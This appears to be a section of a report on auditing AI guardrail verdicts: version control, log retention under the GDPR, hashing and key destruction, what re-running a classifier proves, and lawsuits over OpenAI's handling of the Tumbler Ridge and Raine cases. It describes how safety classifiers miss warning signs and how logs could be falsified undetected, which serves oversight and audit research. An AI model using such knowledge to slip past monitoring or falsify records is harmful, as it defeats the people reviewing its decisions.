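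The Australian Government's *Statement 7*, part of a technical standard for government AI, requires agencies to apply version control to models, training data and training settings. It recommends that they store enough information to restore an earlier state of the system and record a commit hash in audit logs. It gives appeals and court cases as examples of when this would help. However, the version-control requirement exempts third-party software products, the type of software Canada's 2023 clause was written to cover. Developers also often store large weight files outside the version-control system, so agencies should check whether the commit hash covers them.

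### Choosing what to record

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that organisations should keep records of the whole decision process, from commissioning a system to investigating its results. They base this on English administrative law, in which courts usually examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the decision was right. For example, a court does not have to understand how a model works to ask whether officials relied on irrelevant information.

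For the shop, these records would include who chose the 0.70 threshold, what tests supported it and what the supplier had promised. Cobbe and colleagues also recommend contracts that let customers audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. They describe an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property law protected it.

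They don't recommend recording everything, because huge logs create privacy and surveillance risks and can bury the information a reviewer needs. But incomplete records can mislead by suggesting that a problem started in the wrong part of the process. They therefore propose that records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and easy for the intended reader to understand.

Proportionality is difficult to apply to guardrail inputs. A regulator checking how a company approves new thresholds may not need any customer messages, but re-running a past decision requires the exact message, and the operator can't know in advance which decisions someone will dispute.

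### The duty to delete

Under the GDPR, an operator may keep personal data only as long as the purpose for processing it requires. People can also ask the operator to erase their data in certain circumstances, such as when the operator no longer needs it. The operator may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The AI Act generally leaves these rules in place, so its logging duty doesn't justify keeping every message forever.

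The duty to delete conflicts with re-running a decision mainly over the message and its context, which often contain personal data and can't be reconstructed from the other files. Rulesets and thresholds rarely contain personal data, so an operator can usually keep them as long as it likes. The same is often true of weights, but not always. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data protection authorities, said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

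The 2026 amendment adds a duty to delete some test data. Operators may sometimes use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in an AI system. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An operator who planned to rebuild an old classifier might therefore lose some of the data needed to do so.

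AI companies' own retention periods vary widely. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept abuse-monitoring logs for its developer service for up to 30 days. Anthropic kept messages flagged by its safety classifiers for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Under a 30-day limit, an auditor could not re-run a March verdict in September. Under Anthropic's schedule, an auditor in the third year could look up a score but not recompute it, because the message would have been deleted.

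### Storing a hash instead of the message

An operator might delete the message and keep only its hash, relying on the customer to supply a copy if a dispute arises. This doesn't help if nobody else has the message, and a person who received dangerous instructions because the guardrail wrongly allowed a request has little reason to give it to an investigator. The copy must also match exactly. If the customer remembered the padlock question but left out the question mark, the hash would differ, and the shop couldn't tell a small slip from an invented message.

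Hashing also doesn't reliably hide what someone wrote. If a log contains the hash of "Delete my account 48213907", anyone who guessed the form of the message could find the account number by hashing the message with each of the 100 million possible eight-digit numbers. A single modern graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes per second, so this would take less than a tenth of a second. A long, unusual message is much harder to guess, but support chatbots receive many short, predictable ones.

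In their 2014 *Opinion on Anonymisation Techniques*, European data protection authorities classified hashing as pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation, meaning that it replaces identifying details but the result is still personal data. They warned that someone who knows the range of possible inputs can hash them all and look for a match. A shop that erased a message but kept its plain hash beside the customer's account number might therefore not have fully complied with an erasure request.

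Adding a secret random number before hashing, as in a commitment, prevents this kind of guessing. If the shop deletes the number along with the message, the remaining hash is practically useless to an attacker, but the shop can no longer use it to confirm a customer's copy. The shop could send the number to the customer with the chatbot's reply and delete its own copies, leaving the customer to decide whether to keep the evidence. However, few customers would save a random number in case they needed it months later.

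### Keeping messages for a limited time

Deletion can also conflict with a tamper-evident log. If an entry in a hash chain contains the customer's message, deleting the message breaks the chain. The operator can avoid this by storing the message and a secret random number outside the log and putting only a hash of the two in the entry. After an erasure request, the operator deletes the message and the number, and the chain can still be verified.

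Backups are harder to clean because old messages may remain on many disks. An operator can encrypt each message with its own key and delete the key when the retention period ends. The encrypted text may survive in a backup, but nobody can read it without the key. A million 32-byte keys would take up only 32 MB. The operator has to delete every copy of a key, including any in the backups.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, considered similar methods in its 2018 guidance on blockchains, where users can't easily delete data. It said that destroying the key for a keyed hash or an encrypted record could have nearly the same effect as erasing the data. It didn't say the two were equivalent, so an operator who can delete the encrypted text should also do so.

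Destroying keys takes care of deletion but doesn't determine how long to keep the keys. The shop could keep every message for six months, then delete all but the disputed ones, which it would hold until the dispute ended. The GDPR supports this approach by letting the operator refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim. A customer who needs the data for a claim can also ask the operator to keep it, with restrictions on its use, after the operator no longer needs it.

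This protects most customers who notice a mistake quickly. The padlock customer knew immediately that the guardrail had blocked the message and had six months to complain. Wrongly allowed messages are more likely to be lost, because the harm may not be discovered until a year later and the sender may never report it. If the operator kept only borderline messages for longer, it would have to justify the extra time and would still lose the messages that the classifier misjudged with confidence.

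The operator can also have part of the audit done before the messages must be deleted. Each month, an outside auditor could re-run 1,000 random cases from the log and keep only the results. If all 1,000 matched, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of that month's verdicts would fail to reproduce. In a later dispute about another message, the auditor could at least give evidence about how reliably re-run verdicts had matched the logged ones.

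## What a re-run proves and what it leaves unproved

Suppose an auditor re-runs the padlock question in September and gets exactly what the hardware shop logged in March, a score of 0.71095 and the verdict "block". The shop would like to conclude that it treated the customer properly. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The auditor ran the weights, ruleset and software that the shop was using on 3 March.
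2. The stored message and context are genuine and complete.
3. The log is honest about what happened.
4. The shop applied its rules, to this customer and to everyone else.
5. The rules were right.

A match between the re-run and the log shows only that the archived guardrail, stored input and logged result are consistent with one another. Such a match supports some of the premises much better than others.

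### From a match to a proper decision

A matching verdict is weak evidence that the auditor loaded the right classifier. In Gomez and colleagues' study, versions that differed only in their random seeds agreed with each other on an average of 91.7% of texts, so a wrong version of that kind would usually return the logged verdict too. An auditor who was 50% sure of having the right version before the re-run should be only about 52% sure afterwards.

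A matching score is much better evidence than a matching verdict. If a wrong version were equally likely to give any of the roughly 10,000 five-decimal scores within 0.05 of the original, its chance of giving 0.71095 by accident would be about 1 in 10,000. An auditor who has only verdicts can re-run many cases. If verdicts change independently, the chance that a wrong version would match on all of 100 cases is about 1 in 6,000.

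A match can't show that the stored input is complete. Suppose the customer had mentioned earlier that the key fell down a drain, but a faulty server dropped that message before it reached the guardrail. If the log stored only what the guardrail received, the re-run would match because the message was missing from both runs. Only the customer's own copy of the conversation would reveal the fault.

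A match is even weaker evidence that the log is genuine. An employee could invent a blocked message, run it through the March classifier and log the score, and the auditor's re-run would match. Commitments and anchored logs limit when the employee could do this, but they are separate evidence, and the re-run adds little to them.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, makes the same point about a different kind of system. Liu trained small reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error, on two standard control tasks and recorded their steps in a hash-linked ledger. Replaying the steps could verify the record, but it "cannot establish that the recorder was honest". Liu therefore separates several layers of evidence and doesn't use a result from one layer to support a claim about another. Each layer has a rough counterpart for guardrails:

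| Layer | Meaning for Liu's agents | Counterpart for a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trace fidelity | The record is what ran | The re-run gives the logged score and verdict |
| Provenance | Which rule and source produced a decision | The log names the matched rule and the versions |
| Policy description | A limited set of rules summarises the agent | A written policy summarises what the classifier blocks |
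| Behavioural agreement | Two agents act alike in new situations | Two versions give the same verdicts on new messages |
| Causal explanation | Why the agent acted as it did | Which part of the message raised the score |

One of Liu's experiments shows that mixing these layers can be misleading. Liu extracted rules from eight agents that had learned the same task independently. The agents' rule sets overlapped by 56%, but the agents chose the same action in only 51.4% of new situations, no better than chance. These figures come from simple tasks on one hardware setup, so they don't predict how often guardrails would disagree. But the layers are distinct whatever the figures, because two guardrail versions could fit the same written description and still give different verdicts.

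An auditor who has the old weights can also look for a causal explanation. For example, they could remove "without the key" from the padlock question and see how far the score falls. This is a new experiment, and the original match doesn't predict its result.

A re-run that matches the logged verdict is good evidence that the guardrail applied the stored ruleset to this message, particularly if the auditor checks the score and the threshold separately. It is not evidence that other customers were treated the same way. If an employee had exempted a friend from the guardrail, the verdict on this message would still reproduce. Re-running a random sample of messages could reveal unequal treatment, but only if the log includes the exempted messages.

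A match is no evidence that the rules were right. If the shop had mistakenly set its threshold at 0.10 and blocked half its customers, a re-run would still reproduce every one of those verdicts.

### Reading a mismatch

A mismatch has many possible causes, most of them innocent, so it doesn't prove that the original verdict was wrong or that someone falsified the log. Different causes tend to leave different patterns.

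| Possible cause | Typical pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor loaded the wrong weights, ruleset or prompt template | Scores differ on many cases | Compare each file's hash with the log entry |
| The stored input is incomplete or altered | Only some cases differ, such as those with earlier messages | Hash the input again and ask the customer for a copy |
| Rounding in the serving stack | Scores differ slightly, and verdicts change only near the threshold | Re-run the case in batches of different sizes |
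| Random sampling in the guardrail | The same case gives different results each time | Repeat the re-run on a fixed setup |
| A server had the wrong threshold | The score matches but the verdict doesn't | Re-run other cases from the same server and hour |
| Outside data has changed | Only rules that use the data give new results | Restore the data from the time of the verdict |
| A person overrode the guardrail | The re-run matches the original output but not the final decision | Read the override field and staff records |
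| Someone falsified the entry | One case differs, and no technical cause fits | Compare the log with the anchored links |

Suppose the log had stored the whole conversation, including the message about the drain. The auditor re-runs the padlock question and gets 0.40 instead of 0.71. Ten repeats in different batches all give 0.40, so rounding and random sampling are unlikely to explain the difference. The hashes of the weights, ruleset and input all match the log entry.

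The auditor then re-runs 200 other cases from the same day. The scores match for 170, and the other 30 all come from conversations with earlier messages. When the auditor removes the message about the drain, the padlock question scores 0.71. The March server evidently sent only the latest message to the classifier, although the log kept the whole conversation.

This mismatch is more useful to the shop than a match would have been, because it reveals a fault that affected many customers. But the auditor could identify the cause only because other cases were available, since a false entry and a faulty server can look the same in a single case. An auditor who can't find the cause should conclude that the verdict remains unexplained.

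### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

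OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user who is planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary writes that if OpenAI discovered the account today, the company would refer it to the police under the new protocol.

This is a re-evaluation, since both the criteria and the procedure have changed. The people who made it also knew about the attack, and O'Leary doesn't explain how they reached their conclusion. The statement suggests that the old criteria were too narrow, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI applied them correctly in 2025. If it did, the fault lay in the criteria; otherwise, the company could misapply the new criteria in the same way.

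The people suing OpenAI dispute its description of the review. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia makes a similar claim in its own lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI's leaders declined to contact the authorities because the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for threats that were both credible and imminent (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

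Even if these allegations are true, OpenAI may have applied its criteria correctly, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the user had discussed a mass shooting at a shopping mall while using the banned account. Naming a type of target makes a threat more specific but doesn't indicate when an attack might happen. Whether OpenAI misapplied its criteria therefore depends largely on how it defined "imminent" in June 2025 and what the messages revealed about timing.

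OpenAI could re-run the automated detection if it has kept the messages, the classifier and the thresholds. It can't re-run the human review, because the original reviewers now know what happened. The nearest substitute would be giving new reviewers the June 2025 messages and criteria, with identifying details removed and similar accounts mixed in. If most of them chose to refer the account, this would be evidence that OpenAI had misapplied its criteria, though imperfect evidence because some reviewers would probably recognise such a well-known case.

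Outsiders may soon have some of the records they need for this. On 3 December 2026, a US federal judge ordered the release of the attacker's chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs contain what the reviewers had to judge, but their criteria and reasoning are in other documents. British Columbia calls the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records the most important evidence, according to Capriel's *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (2026).

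The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce information about its policies, its practices and ChatGPT's interactions with the attacker. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

OpenAI denies the allegations and in November asked the US court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting. According to McIntyre, the company argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

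A re-run might be more informative about the attacker's second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. Engineers could run the old version of the detection system on the account's data. If it failed to detect her, the system was too weak, but if it did detect her, either OpenAI had never run the check on that account or an alert was lost.

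### The scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI over his death. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm content, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. They also allege that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

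The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations "in real-time". If the figures come from OpenAI's own log, someone looked them up. But the complaint doesn't identify a log or a classifier version in its account of the scores. It names only the Moderation API, which is also open to outside developers. Someone who had the conversations could have sent them to the API after Adam's death and counted the results.

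The timing makes it plausible that the scores were calculated later. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quoted the same figures on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first sued. The family had searched Adam's devices after his death, and plaintiffs usually obtain a company's internal records only once a lawsuit is under way. This evidence is circumstantial, and the complaint doesn't establish when the scores were first produced or which version produced them.

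If OpenAI logged the scores at the time, they are evidence of what its systems detected while Adam was alive. If someone calculated them later, they come from whichever model the service was running on the day of the calculation. They would then show that a classifier could pick up warning signs in the conversations, but the live system might have given different scores. In a negligence case, this could determine whether the scores are evidence of what the company knew or of what it should have known.

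If a single model version later scored every message, the rise in flags between December and April could not have come from a model update. An auditor using the scores logged at the time would have to rule that out.

The count of 377 also depends on a threshold that the complaint doesn't give. Of the flagged messages, 181 scored above 50%, so the system must have flagged the other 196 at a lower threshold. The complaint also doesn't specify whether the 377 include ChatGPT's replies as well as Adam's messages. An auditor would need both details to reproduce the count.

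The Raines also allege that a photograph of a noose, which Adam uploaded on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. If the live system gave that score, it missed an extremely serious warning, and an exact re-run would confirm the failure without excusing it. If the score came from a later test of the photograph alone, it would reveal a weakness in the tested classifier but wouldn't establish what ChatGPT's own checks returned, especially if they used the earlier conversations as context.

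OpenAI could resolve the question by producing the original log entries, with their times, scores, thresholds and model versions. The Raines' lawyers could also explain when and how they obtained the figures. Running the conversations through an old model version would be less conclusive. If the results were again 377, 181 and 23, that version would be a likely source of the figures, but the match would not show when someone first ran it on the conversations.

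No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The Raine case is one of the San Francisco lawsuits known as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. There were twelve in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and 33 by December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability law, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains.

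### Reproducible verdicts that are arbitrary or wrong

An operator can reproduce a verdict even if it was arbitrary. Suppose a website's archived classifier removes a sarcastic comment in all 1,000 re-runs, but only 11 of 20 versions trained with different random seeds remove it. An operator who only re-ran the archived classifier would not learn that the verdict depended largely on chance.

A website that suspects this problem has to compare different versions, which is a separate test from a re-run. It could send comments on which the versions disagree to a person. If all 20 versions removed the comment, the verdict would no longer look like an accident of the seed, but it could still be wrong, because all 20 might have learned the same mistake from the training data.

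An operator may also be unable to reproduce a verdict that was clearly right. Suppose the website removed a comment that threatened to burn down a named neighbour's house, and later lost the classifier. Nobody can recover the original score, but a moderator can check the comment against the rules in force at the time and conclude that the removal was right.

This fresh review supports the result but doesn't show how the website reached it. Because it covers only one comment, it also can't show whether the old classifier reacted to the neighbour's surname and ignored the threat, or whether the website left up identical threats by other people.

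### When a person should look again

A fresh human review is probably a better remedy than a re-run for most people whose messages a guardrail wrongly blocks. In the padlock case, a staff member can consider the lost key even if the customer first mentions it in the complaint. A re-run can't include that information, because adding it would change the input.

The original records matter more when the dispute is about the operator's conduct. If the customer suspects that an employee blocked the message on a whim, a sympathetic reviewer can't settle the matter by rereading it. Similarly, in the case of the families suing OpenAI, a new opinion about the messages can't establish what OpenAI's systems and staff concluded at the time.

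A reviewer also has to know which rules to apply. They use the old rules to test whether the operator made the right decision at the time, and the current rules to determine what should happen now. A blocked customer usually benefits from whichever set is more lenient, but an investigator needs the two answers separately.

Human review has weaknesses that a re-run doesn't. A reviewer who sees the original verdict first may be reluctant to contradict it, and one who knows that someone later came to harm may find the warning signs more obvious than they were. Operators can reduce both problems by hiding the verdict and the outcome until the reviewer has decided. Having two reviewers judge the case independently would also show whether reasonable people disagree about it. Human review also takes time, so an operator that needs to check 10,000 verdicts would have to re-run them all and have people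 review only a sample.

One check may pass while the other fails. If the re-run reproduces the padlock verdict but a reviewer rejects it, the shop should answer the customer and then correct the classifier or the rule, because other customers will hit the same fault. If the re-run doesn't reproduce the verdict but the reviewer upholds it, the block can stand while the shop finds out what is wrong with its records.

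Reviews usually begin with a complaint, so they tend to miss decisions that affect people who don't know about them. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge could have appealed against OpenAI's decision not to contact the police. The operator has to choose such cases for a second review itself, and disagreement among its staff is a good reason to choose one. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the authorities about the account.
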